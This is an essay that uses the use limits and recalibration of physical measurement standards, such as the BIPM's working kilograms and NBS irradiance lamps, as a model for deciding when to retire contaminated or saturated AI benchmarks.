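# Use limits on working measurement standards as a model for retiring AI benchmarks

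## Working standards, traceability and benchmark scores

A working standard is an object, material or system of known value, typically something like a one-kilogram test weight, that a laboratory routinely uses to check its measuring instruments. Weights wear and absorb moisture, so metrologists (measurement scientists) do not trust a working standard's value indefinitely. They set a limit, which may be a number of months or hours of use, or a tolerance that the standard has to meet at each check. When a standard reaches its limit, they compare it again with a better standard or take it out of service.

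People who evaluate AI models have a similar problem. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. When a benchmark is heavily used, its questions and answers turn up in the text that later models learn from, and developers tune their models towards it. Scores then rise for reasons that may have little to do with what the benchmark was built to measure. One possible remedy is to agree in advance on a limit to each benchmark's use, as laboratories do for working standards. Whether this would work depends on what calibration does.

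### From the kilogram to the shop scale

When an inspector tests a grocer's scale in the United States, she puts a field weight on it and reads the display. According to NIST, the country's national measurement laboratory, the inspector's office periodically compares its field weights with working standards in the state or local laboratory, because moisture and wear can change the weights slightly. The laboratory calibrates its working standards against reference weights supplied by NIST, and those return to NIST from time to time for comparison with the official kilogram. Staff use the standards near the top of this chain far less often than the weights at the bottom.

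The terms come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains for eight international organisations. Under entry 5.1, a *measurement standard* needs a stated value and a stated uncertainty as well as a physical form. One example is a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion. A note adds that the value and uncertainty must hold when the standard is used, so an old certificate is not enough by itself. The VIM defines a working standard as one used routinely to calibrate or verify instruments, and it usually takes its value from a reference standard.

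No comparison is perfect, and each one passes its imperfection down. JCGM's entry 2.40, *calibration hierarchy*, states flatly that uncertainty necessarily increases along the sequence. Some invented round figures show how. Suppose the laboratory knows its reference weight with a standard uncertainty of 1 mg, that comparing the working weight with it adds 2 mg, and that comparing the field weight with the working weight adds 5 mg. Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

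- working weight: √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 mg
- field weight: √(1² + 2² + 5²) ≈ 5.5 mg

The shop scale shows only whole grams, and that rounding alone contributes a standard uncertainty of about 289 mg. The weights add almost nothing, so the combined uncertainty of the reading is still about 289 mg.

If the field weight lost 50 mg through wear, the grocer's customers would never notice, but a laboratory that used it to calibrate other weights would be wrong by about nine times its stated uncertainty. The tolerable amount of drift depends on how the weight is used, and someone has to decide it before the weight is checked.

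### Traceability belongs to a result

JCGM's entry 2.41, *metrological traceability*, defines traceability as a property of a measurement result, so strictly a weight or a laboratory cannot be traceable. The result can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of ...", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. The trade journal Quality Magazine notes that sending an instrument away for calibration, even to NIST, therefore does not make its later readings traceable. The owner must also understand and control the system that carries values and uncertainties from one step to the next. If the inspector drops her weight on a concrete floor, the certificate is still a true record of last spring's calibration, but her readings this afternoon are no longer traceable.

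Under the notes to the definition, anyone who names a reference must give the time at which it entered the chain. Traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake. JCGM also lists the elements that ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, looks for when it confirms traceability. They include a documented uncertainty, a documented procedure, accredited technical competence (now usually under ISO/IEC 17025) and calibration intervals. On ILAC's reading, then, a limit on the time between calibrations is part of what makes a result traceable. Whoever reports the result is responsible for all this. Under its own policy, NIST leaves other organisations to establish the traceability of their measurements.

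### What happens when a standard reaches its limit

Most working standards are recalibrated, not discarded, when they reach a use limit. In the commercial chain that NIST outlines, a company calibrates its customers' units with its working standard. After an appropriate interval, each customer sends the unit back for recalibration and then continues to use it. A worn weight, for example, is returned with a corrected value, a new uncertainty and a new date.

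Laboratories dispose of standards that are consumed or damaged by use. The clearest examples are chemical reference substances, which are uniform materials of established identity and purity. A pharmaceutical laboratory tests a drug by comparing it with one of these substances, and every test uses up some of the substance. WHO's *General guidelines for the establishment, maintenance and distribution of chemical reference substances* (2007) explain that the substance is an integral part of the drug's specification, so the specification changes if the substance deteriorates.

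Even here the guidelines avoid a conventional expiry date, because it would make laboratories throw away satisfactory material. Instead, the issuing body retests its stock at intervals it can lengthen or shorten. It sets the largest permitted departure from the assigned value in advance, and if a batch exceeds that limit, the body either re-establishes the batch's value or replaces the batch. Several per cent of degradation products may be harmless in a substance used only to identify a drug but unacceptable in one used to measure how much of the drug a tablet contains.

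Stricter rules apply to an opened vial because air and moisture have reached the contents and may have changed them. WHO advises laboratories to buy only enough for their short-term needs, prefers single-use units, and calls for more frequent retesting when several tests draw on one container. A batch that changes colour should be withdrawn even if analysis finds no significant degradation, because users will have lost confidence in it. When the issuing body replaces a primary batch, everyone who took a value from the old batch must recalibrate against the new one.

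### Benchmarks, and a proposed mapping

The simplest AI benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key. An evaluator gives the questions to a model and reports the share it answers correctly. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, noted that the leading developers kept reporting scores on all three, although GPT-4, with some prompting and decoding tricks, already scored close to 100% on GSM8K. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models are all so close to the maximum score that it no longer separates them.

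A score of 87% on 1,000 problems is interesting only as evidence of how a model performs on a wider set of tasks, which may be called the reference tasks. Saxon and colleagues illustrate how this link can fail with a studious scholar and an answer key that both score 100% on an exam, though the key can answer only the questions on that exam. A model that was trained on the questions and answers, a problem evaluators call contamination, falls somewhere between the two, and evaluators can't tell where from the score alone.

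The table sets out how the laboratory terms might carry over.

| Term | For weights | Proposed counterpart for benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The laboratory's best weights, which it uses rarely | The reference tasks that a score should inform people about |
| Working standard | The weights in routine use | The benchmark items in routine use |
| Use | One comparison, with its handling and wear | One exposure of items or scores that could influence a later model: a scored run, a submission, a publication |
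| Drift | The mass moves away from its stated value | The same score comes to stand for something different on the reference tasks |
| Recalibration | Comparison with a better weight, then a new value and a return to service | Comparison with fresh or private items, then a new account of what a score stands for |
| Withdrawal | Removal of a damaged or unstable weight | An end to the use of the benchmark for comparing models |

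The analogy needs testing at every row, but some of it fits better than one might expect. An inspector puts a known weight on a scale to find the scale's error, and an evaluator gives a model questions with known answers to find the model's errors, so the benchmark corresponds to the weight and the model to the scale. The arithmetic also works in principle. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) treats counts and ratios as "quantities with the unit one", and a fraction of correct answers is a ratio of two counts.

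Other parts of the analogy fit less well. A weight's certificate gives its value and uncertainty, but a benchmark's answer key gives only the right response to each item, not what a total of 87% corresponds to on the reference tasks. Without that value at the start, an evaluator has no baseline for measuring drift, and it is an open question whether something as loosely defined as a capability can serve as a reference at all. The comparison with physical wear is also misleading, because a weight changes while the scale's design stays the same, whereas a benchmark's text stays the same while the models change. A single careless publication of an answer key can also spoil every copy of a benchmark at once, whereas a laboratory that mishandles a weight spoils only that weight.

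A leaked question therefore seems more like WHO's opened vial than a worn weight, because nobody can undo the leak. Public benchmarks would then normally be withdrawn rather than recalibrated, the opposite of ordinary laboratory practice.

### Earlier calls for metrology in AI evaluation

As early as 2019, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo argued in *Metrology for AI* that a benchmark is a measuring instrument and that anyone who reports a result from it should also report the instrument's characteristics. They asked above all for precision, meaning how much repeated measurements vary, and resolution, the smallest difference the instrument can detect.

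Welty and colleagues used WS353, a set of 353 word pairs, as their worked example. Its creators had people rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and researchers scored AI systems by how closely each system's ranking of the pairs matched the ranking by average human rating. The human ratings varied widely, with a mean standard deviation of 1.7 points per pair. Two pairs had to differ by about 1.8 points before a separate panel agreed 95% of the time on which was more similar. Four published systems had rank correlations with the human averages of 0.739 to 0.841, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best had counted as a real improvement. When Welty and colleagues computed the correlations separately for each rater, they found no statistically significant difference between any two of the four systems.

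They also collected the ratings again, with the original guidelines and new raters. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Many of the other word pairs whose ratings changed a lot also included named entities, some of which had changed or faded from public attention since the first collection. The top system's correlation with the ratings dropped from 0.841 to 0.748 on this repeat and to 0.670 on another, though the order of the four systems stayed the same. Different raters account for some of this, but part of it is very probably drift with calendar time, because the world changed while the original ratings stayed fixed. Contamination did not contribute. Welty and colleagues treated the result as a question of reproducibility and did not ask how often a benchmark's reference values need renewing.

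Saxon and colleagues wanted something larger, a separate discipline of "model metrology" with its own practitioners. Astronomers and microbiologists once built their own lenses and later left the job to specialists, and Saxon and colleagues proposed a similar split between building models and measuring them. They favoured benchmarks that test a narrow, concrete job under rules that a domain expert supplies, generate fresh test cases, and run easily on a customer's own model. Their motivating case was a failure that no general benchmark score would have predicted, in which an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist and the airline had to honour it.

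Saxon and colleagues would therefore address leakage by no longer using fixed items. They concede that this is an incomplete solution, because dynamic benchmarks also go stale when developers exploit quirks of the generator or of the model that supervises it. They also point to the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run shared tasks since 2006 and adds new language pairs and domains every year. In practice this comes close to a calendar limit, but it follows the conference's schedule, and they present it as an example of good research culture.

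In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities for AI safety after a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, with a separate heading for metrology for risk assessment. They found that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They called for evaluators to keep their test materials secure and maintain them over time, so that developers have less chance to game them. They also called for testing arrangements under which a developer does not learn exactly which evaluations an outside auditor ran. Those arrangements would reduce how much each run reveals, but would not set a limit on the number of runs.

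Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a formal theory that draws on the mathematics of measurement, metrology and psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits from test answers. It divides an AI system into layers, from chips up to social context. Calibration and traceability to physical units apply readily to the chips, in quantities such as voltage and energy. At the level of behaviour, where benchmarks operate, Perrier expects to rely on psychometric methods. This is a reason for caution about the mapping above, because traceability in the familiar sense applies several layers away from a benchmark score.

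Metrologists have begun to consider AI. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a November 2025 workshop where four experts from national laboratories spoke to the group responsible for guidance on uncertainty. The workshop's main conclusions were that metrology and AI need a shared terminology and that uncertainty matters in AI classification.

Welty and colleagues, Saxon and colleagues, and Perrier do not propose a use limit for benchmarks, meaning a number of runs, a date or a failed check after which evaluators should stop trusting the scores. The risk-assessment chapter of the Singapore Consensus, which covers benchmarks and metrology, does not propose one either. The closest proposals are that Saxon and colleagues advise refreshing the generators and the Singapore chapter calls for maintenance over time, but neither specifies when to do this.

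## How standards laboratories limit use: the kilogram and the standard lamp

From 1889 to 2019, a platinum-iridium cylinder called the international prototype defined the kilogram. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it in a safe at Sèvres with six official copies. Because handling can wear metal away, the BIPM almost never took the prototype out, and between 1992 and 2014 it calibrated other countries' kilograms with ten working standards of the same alloy. When it compared these with the prototype again, they had drifted much more than it had estimated. Metrologists attributed the drift to use and began to limit how much they used the standards. In 2019 they found a second kind of drift that limiting use alone could not reveal.

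### A unit kept by comparing weights with one another

The BIPM calibrated the working standards against the prototype in 1992, with a standard uncertainty of 2.3 micrograms (µg). After that, staff could compare them only with one another. Weighing two standards against each other gives only the difference between their masses, so staff had to assume that the masses of some standards had not changed. According to CCM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), the minutes of the international expert committee on mass, staff chose whichever assumption made the whole set look most stable since the previous comparison.

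Suppose, using invented figures, that three standards have lost 10, 12 and 30 µg. Weighing them against each other shows that, relative to the first, the second has become 2 µg lighter and the third 20 µg lighter. Staff would naturally conclude that the first two are nearly stable and the third is worn. If they lower the third's assigned value by about 19 µg, the values are consistent again, but all three are about 11 µg too high. Further weighing within the set cannot reveal this error.

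In 2013 the BIPM put the uncertainty of its working unit at 7 µg. A year later, while preparing for a new definition of the kilogram, it brought out the prototype for comparison and found that the unit was off by 35 µg. Every working standard had lost between 18 and 88 µg. Michael Stock (2015) explained in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* that the BIPM had noticed the standards drifting relative to one another but had missed the drift they shared. It had kept assigning the worn standards too much mass, so customers' kilograms calibrated against them received values that were too high.

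The laboratories preparing the new definition needed at least one experiment to reach an uncertainty of 20 parts in a billion, so an error of 35 parts in a billion mattered. At the CCM's meeting, Carl Williams of NIST called the mismatch between the 35 µg error and the 7 µg uncertainty the biggest issue, and Stock agreed. Lars Nielsen, of the Danish metrology institute, had already found a possible problem with the scale, but his work was only then being published.

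Standards compared only with one another can therefore agree closely and all be wrong. Evaluators who judge a benchmark by its agreement with other benchmarks run the same risk. If the same web pages leak the answers to all of them, the scores can rise together and still agree.

### Why the BIPM blamed use

The rarely used weights had hardly changed. Staff first cleaned the prototype and its six copies, removing an average of 15 µg of dirt from each. Relative to the prototype, the copies had changed in mass by an average of only 1 µg since the previous campaign. Storage in the BIPM's safe could not explain this stability, because the French Academy of Sciences' kilogram no. 34 had spent the same 22 years unused in Paris and had also changed by 1 µg. Two working standards that the BIPM reserved for special use had lost 18 and 33 µg, and the standards it used most had lost the most. All the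 weights were made of the same alloy and had aged for the same period, so the obvious difference was use.

These comparisons could not show whether the prototype and its copies had all changed together. Laboratories can now test that without relying on the prototype or its copies, because the kilogram's definition has been based on a constant of nature since 2019. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, found that the average of the new realizations was 10.7 µg below the unit kept on the working standards, a difference smaller than its standard uncertainty of 13.6 µg.

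Estefanía de Mirandés of the BIPM looked for the cause of the losses in 546 comparisons from 1992 to 2013. She fitted several models, and those in which mass changed with the number of weighings, at a separate rate for each standard on each weighing machine, fitted better than those in which it changed steadily with time. Adding a time trend improved the fit slightly, but she judged this to be overfitting. She then varied the date at which wear began. For a machine called the HK1000, the best date was clearly 2004, and technicians had modified that machine in July 2004. The modelled drift almost stopped after 2010, when the HK1000 went out of service. These dates are strong evidence for wear because they came from the weighings and matched the machine's history.

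Other members of the committee were less sure of the model. De Mirandés had given her corrected values an uncertainty of 3 µg, and Williams pointed out that this excluded the disagreement between the models, which she put at 17 µg. Martin Milton, the BIPM's director, replied that including it would have made the error in the unit look insignificant when he was sure it was real. This is a weak reason to leave out a source of uncertainty. But the comparison with the prototype had already established the 35 µg error, and the BIPM needed the model mainly to work out when the error had built up.

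The BIPM considered the offset negligible before 2003 and corrected only the certificates it had issued from 2003 to 2013. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, gives corrections that grow from about 4 µg for a calibration in 2003 to 35 µg for one in 2013. PTB had passed the error on to its customers, so it offered them corrected certificates for recent high-accuracy calibrations and recommended recalibration if their last calibration was more than five years old.

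A review in 2003 would therefore have found about a decade of good stability, and someone might reasonably have used that record to justify a longer interval. A year later, a modified machine began to wear the weights. A record of past drift supports a limit only while the standard is used in the same way.

The number of weighings is also only a rough guide to wear. In *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, de Mirandés (2016) found that wear had not stopped after all and attributed most of the wear since 2010 to a newer machine, the M_one. Another machine, the Metrotec, seemed almost harmless despite a very large number of weighings. Standard no. 63, for instance, had been weighed 1,129 times on the Metrotec and 302 times on the M_one.

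Even on the same machines, two weights may wear differently. The special-use standards, nos. 25 and 73, had nearly identical histories:

| Standard | HK1000 weighings | Metrotec weighings | M_one weighings | Mass lost, 1992 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 25 | 110 | 94 | 61 | 18 µg |
| No. 73 | 114 | 88 | 62 | 33 µg |

A limit on the number of uses is only as good as the measurement of each use's effect. The BIPM could estimate that effect because it had recorded every weighing, including which machine was used. Anyone counting uses of a benchmark would need similar detail, because a run on the evaluator's own computer may expose almost nothing, while publishing the answers exposes everything.

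### Three levels of use

In February 2015 the CCM accepted a new scheme for the working standards. The BIPM would make fewer weighings in total and divide its standards, which would soon number twelve, into three groups with very different amounts of use. It would also handle customers' calibrations in two batches a year instead of year-round. *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) gives the frequencies in the table.

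| Group | Number of standards | Planned use | Check on its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 6 | 4 to 10 times a year | Yearly comparison with the limited-use group |
| Limited use | 3 | Once a year | Comparison with the exceptional-use group every five years |
| Exceptional use | 3 | Once in five years, after cleaning | Comparison with two official copies every ten years |

Staff calibrate each batch of customers' kilograms against two of the six current-use standards and leave the other four idle. They then compare the two with the four, assuming that the average mass of the idle ones has not changed. If the two now weigh less relative to the four, staff attribute the loss to the batch and lower the values of the two used standards.

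This check cannot detect a loss that all six standards share, because all six are used over the course of a year. So once a year staff compare them with the three limited-use standards, which have not been used since the previous comparison. This time they assume that the average of those three has not changed. Every five years they check the limited-use group in turn against the exceptional-use group.

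If each use removes the same mass, *w*, a standard used *n*₁ times loses *w*(*n*₁ − *n*₂) more than one used *n*₂ times. As an invented example, suppose each use removes 0.4 µg, and in one year staff use a current-use standard eight times and a limited-use standard once. The first loses 3.2 µg and the second 0.4 µg. Staff see only the difference, 2.8 µg, but they can divide it by the seven extra uses to recover the loss per use, 0.4 µg. If they had used both standards eight times, the difference would have been zero and they would not have detected the wear.

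Under the old arrangement, the BIPM already used its two special-use standards much less than most of the others, but each had still been through more than 250 weighings, and they had lost 18 and 33 µg. The new scheme made the differences in use much larger and set dates for staff to check them.

The scheme produced results quickly. Stock (2017), in *Report from the BIPM mass laboratories*, reported that the two standards used for the first batch of 2015 proved unstable. Before an international comparison in 2016, a check against the limited-use group led to a correction of −2.5 µg. Over 2015 and 2016, the resulting values agreed within 1 µg with the predictions of a model based on past wear. De Mirandés also found that two of the limited-use standards, nos. 9 and 31, were stable while four of the current-use standards were losing mass, and recommended keeping the scheme.

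### Contamination that the groups had in common

Metal also gains mass from the air, as the dirt on the prototype had shown. If every standard gains *c* micrograms a year and loses *w* per use, then after *t* years one with *n*₁ uses has changed by *ct* − *wn*₁ and another with *n*₂ uses by *ct* − *wn*₂. When staff compare the two, *ct* cancels, so they can measure wear but not contamination, however precise the comparison is.

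The remedy is to clean one group and not the others, but cleaning interrupts a standard's history. When Stock presented the scheme in 2015, Roman Schwartz of PTB asked how the BIPM would handle cleaning. Stock said the details were still open but the BIPM would tend not to clean the standards regularly. Schwartz recommended not cleaning them at all, to keep their histories continuous. The BIPM later planned to clean only the exceptional-use standards, just before each use, to return them to their 2014 mass.

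Their first turn came in 2019. Stock and Davidson (2020) write in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that the current-use and limited-use groups had gained about 9 µg of contamination compared with the cleaned standards, with an uncertainty of about 4 µg. This averages 1.8 µg a year over five years. The BIPM decided to raise the values of the limited-use standards by this amount every year, which would also raise the values of the current-use standards through their yearly calibration.

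In February 2021 it also sent its calibration customers a table of estimated corrections to the working standards. The corrections rose from 1.8 µg for 2015 to 7.2 µg for 2018. These estimates were based on the assumptions that the contamination had built up at a constant rate and that the current-use standards had picked up about as much as the exceptional-use ones.

The BIPM knew that the scheme could not measure shared contamination, so it had increased the stated uncertainty a little every year to allow for it. The uncertainty on its certificates rose from 3.5 to 4.5 µg during 2015 and 2016, and the correction it later estimated for 2016 was 3.6 µg. An allowance for drift that nobody can yet measure is crude, but this one kept the 2016 values within about one standard uncertainty of the later estimate, whereas before 2014 the error had reached five times the stated uncertainty.

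Stock (2025), in *Work program of the BIPM mass laboratories*, reported that the next comparison with the exceptional-use standards, in 2024, found the values of the other two groups 3 µg too high. The BIPM then reduced the correction it adds from 1.5 µg to 1.0 µg a year, about what Stock had expected in 2015. Since the 3 µg error was within the estimated uncertainty of 5 µg, he concluded that the scheme worked reliably.

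Comparing the three groups can thus reveal differences in wear, but not a change that affects all of them equally. The BIPM needs to limit use to control wear and to correct for contamination based on elapsed time, and it can check that correction only by treating one group differently. Comparing tiers of test items has the same limitation. A benchmark's private questions may never leak, but they can still go out of date at the same rate as its public ones, and comparing the two sets would not show it.

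### Lamps and burning hours

Lamps are a more direct example of a limit on use, because their output changes as they burn. Laboratories use lamps of known output to calibrate instruments that measure light. One quantity measured this way is spectral irradiance, the power of the light that falls on a given area at each wavelength. According to *The NBS Scale of Spectral Irradiance* (Walker, Saunders and colleagues, 1988), the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) kept its scale on four 1,000-watt quartz-halogen lamps and recalibrated them every 50 to 100 burning hours.

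The manufacturer's rated life for this type of lamp was 500 hours, so the NBS would have recalibrated each one between four and nine times before it reached that age. Time in storage did not count toward a lamp's allowance.

The figure applies to that type of lamp and that job. Walker and colleagues also used a vacuum lamp with a tungsten strip, which drifted by less than 0.02% per 100 hours as long as they ran it at a single current. They assigned the irradiance scale an uncertainty, at three standard deviations, of 1.0% at best and 6.5% at the infrared end. If its drift rate held, the strip lamp could burn for thousands of hours before its drift approached even 1.0%. A sensible limit on hours depends on both how fast the lamp drifts and how much error users can tolerate.

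The 50-to-100-hour interval dates from 1988 and may not be NIST's present rule. In a more recent NIST paper, *Validation of the dissemination of spectral irradiance values using FEL lamps* (2012), Johnson, Graham and colleagues list drift as one of several sources of uncertainty, along with errors in the lamp's current, alignment and distance. They note that many customers transfer the values of their NIST lamps to their own working lamps, so that they burn the expensive NIST lamps for fewer hours. To check one such customer, ITT in Rochester, New York, they took a portable bench with three light detectors there, and their results agreed with ITT's within the combined uncertainties.

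NIST had also used detectors to check its own lamps. Yoon and Gibson (2002) monitored the working lamps and a set of check lamps with filter radiometers, which measure light through a coloured filter, and found that NIST's irradiance scale had changed by no more than 1.5% in visible light between 1993 and 1999. Radiometers can drift too, but they have no filament to burn away, so they are unlikely to drift in the same way as the lamps. From 1992 to 2014 the BIPM had no comparable check on its working kilograms, because it could weigh them only against other kilograms that were made of the same alloy and were also in regular use.

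## Defining the reference tasks a score should trace to

The BIPM found its 35 µg error by comparing its working standards with the prototype. An evaluator who suspects that a benchmark has drifted also needs to know what its scores originally represented, so choosing reference tasks comes before setting any limit.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the capability under test, such as legal reasoning, from the task a model receives and the metric that turns its answers into a number. It also distinguishes capability tests from studies of what happens once people use a system. An evaluator could tie a score to a defined population of tasks, to tasks that human experts have timed or marked, or to how well models later perform in real work.

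### A defined population of tasks

Suppose an evaluator writes a rule that includes every bug report closed in 2025 in 200 named code repositories, if the fix came with an automatic test. She draws 500 reports at random and has a model try to fix the bugs. Her score estimates the reference value, which is the share of all eligible bugs that the model would fix. Anyone with the rule can estimate the same value by drawing another 500 reports. For a true success rate *p* and *n* items, the standard error from sampling is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.8 percentage points at 80% on 500 items.

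The sampling error matters only if the score is meant to estimate performance on tasks outside the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, points to statistical models that distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalised accuracy. A use limit protects the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy. A model that has memorised all 500 answers is 100% accurate on those items, but its score doesn't show how well it would do on others.

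Few benchmarks come with such a rule. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. The paper treats the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling at all, and 7.0% relied on it entirely. Another 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is little evidence of how well it handles problems with larger numbers. AIME questions may be a good population to sample from, but they are a narrower one than "mathematics".

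The rule also has to fix the test conditions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking study, on the 14 benchmarks and three models they share. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but 0.25 on the other four, where models wrote free answers that had to match a label exactly. Desai and colleagues think formatting was the likely cause, because HELM's prompts included a few worked examples and theirs had none. A rank correlation across only three models is very crude, but the gap is a good reason to include the prompt in the reference task's definition.

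Even carefully redrawn test items can fail to match the original population. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Koyejo describes the new set as a harder draw from the same task. If so, an evaluator who blamed the fall on leakage would have been wrong. She could avoid this mistake by drawing all her items at the start and setting some aside.

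### Tasks that human experts have timed

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses human working time as its reference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. The value of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve:

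log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 0.5, the left side is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β), which METR calls the 50% time horizon. With invented values of α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, and *t* in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. A model with α = 4 and the same β would have a horizon of 256 minutes.

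METR's times have one clear advantage over a percentage: they belong to individual tasks, so they can be reused with those tasks in a new test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a human baseline on a whole benchmark is of little use once a harder benchmark replaces it, and argues for relying on the difficulty of the items instead.

The human times rest on little data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of its 228 tasks it used an expert's estimate because it had no valid timing. The longest tasks have the least data. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Four attempts at each of those 31 tasks would take at least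 992 hours of skilled work, so nobody is likely to repeat the calibration often.

The resulting uncertainty is large:

- In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often contributes a factor of two in each direction. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.
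- In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, much as the BIPM's worn kilograms still agreed with one another. Such an error is acceptable for estimating the growth rate, but not for deciding whether a model can do a day's work.

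The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also cite work on video understanding, and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, where human time predicted AI success poorly. Human time is a usable reference for METR's software tasks, but using it for other tasks requires new evidence.

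METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published new evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

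In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The reference for tasks like these is a panel's judgement, and measuring it again requires a comparable panel. Welty and colleagues' repeat of the word-similarity ratings shows how far a second panel's ratings can differ from the first's.

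### Later performance in real work

A company choosing a model mostly wants to know how well it will do the company's own work. Here the people who receive the work assign the value. For example, an engineer accepts or rejects the code, or a doctor judges the advice. They measure again by following new cases.

The gap between this reference and a benchmark can be wide. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm scores it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For instance, METR's tasks can all be scored automatically and involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with.

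Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the two companies. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons derived from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He converted a general capability index into METR-style horizons to get the benchmark figures, so some of the ratio may come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's. But a conversion error would have to be very large to explain all of a 33-fold difference.

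An easier approach is to weight benchmark results by how often users make each kind of request. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. After weighting, this is about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused hateful or toxic request in 15,000. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which only real data could confirm.

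Results from real work are a poor reference for deciding when to retire a benchmark, because they arrive late and change for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. If engineers start to trust a model and give it harder jobs, its success rate falls. The benchmark then appears to overstate the model's ability more than before, even if no test items have leaked. Outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement, because the company holds the records. These results are much more useful for deciding whether the benchmark was worth having.

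### Was there ever a chain?

A critic can object that this argument assumes benchmark scores once had a definite meaning, when they never did. Nobody has agreed on a unit of reasoning the way laboratories agreed on the kilogram, and Perrier argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. If a "reasoning" benchmark never measured reasoning, leaked answers can't break its connection to reasoning.

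The reviews strongly support this objection. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" measure different things. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to formatting. Among the rest, the correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often as high as those within each group.

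They repeated the test on individual answers, hiding a fifth of them and predicting those from the rest. They gave each model either one ability overall or a separate ability for each benchmark. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, using separate abilities improved accuracy by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

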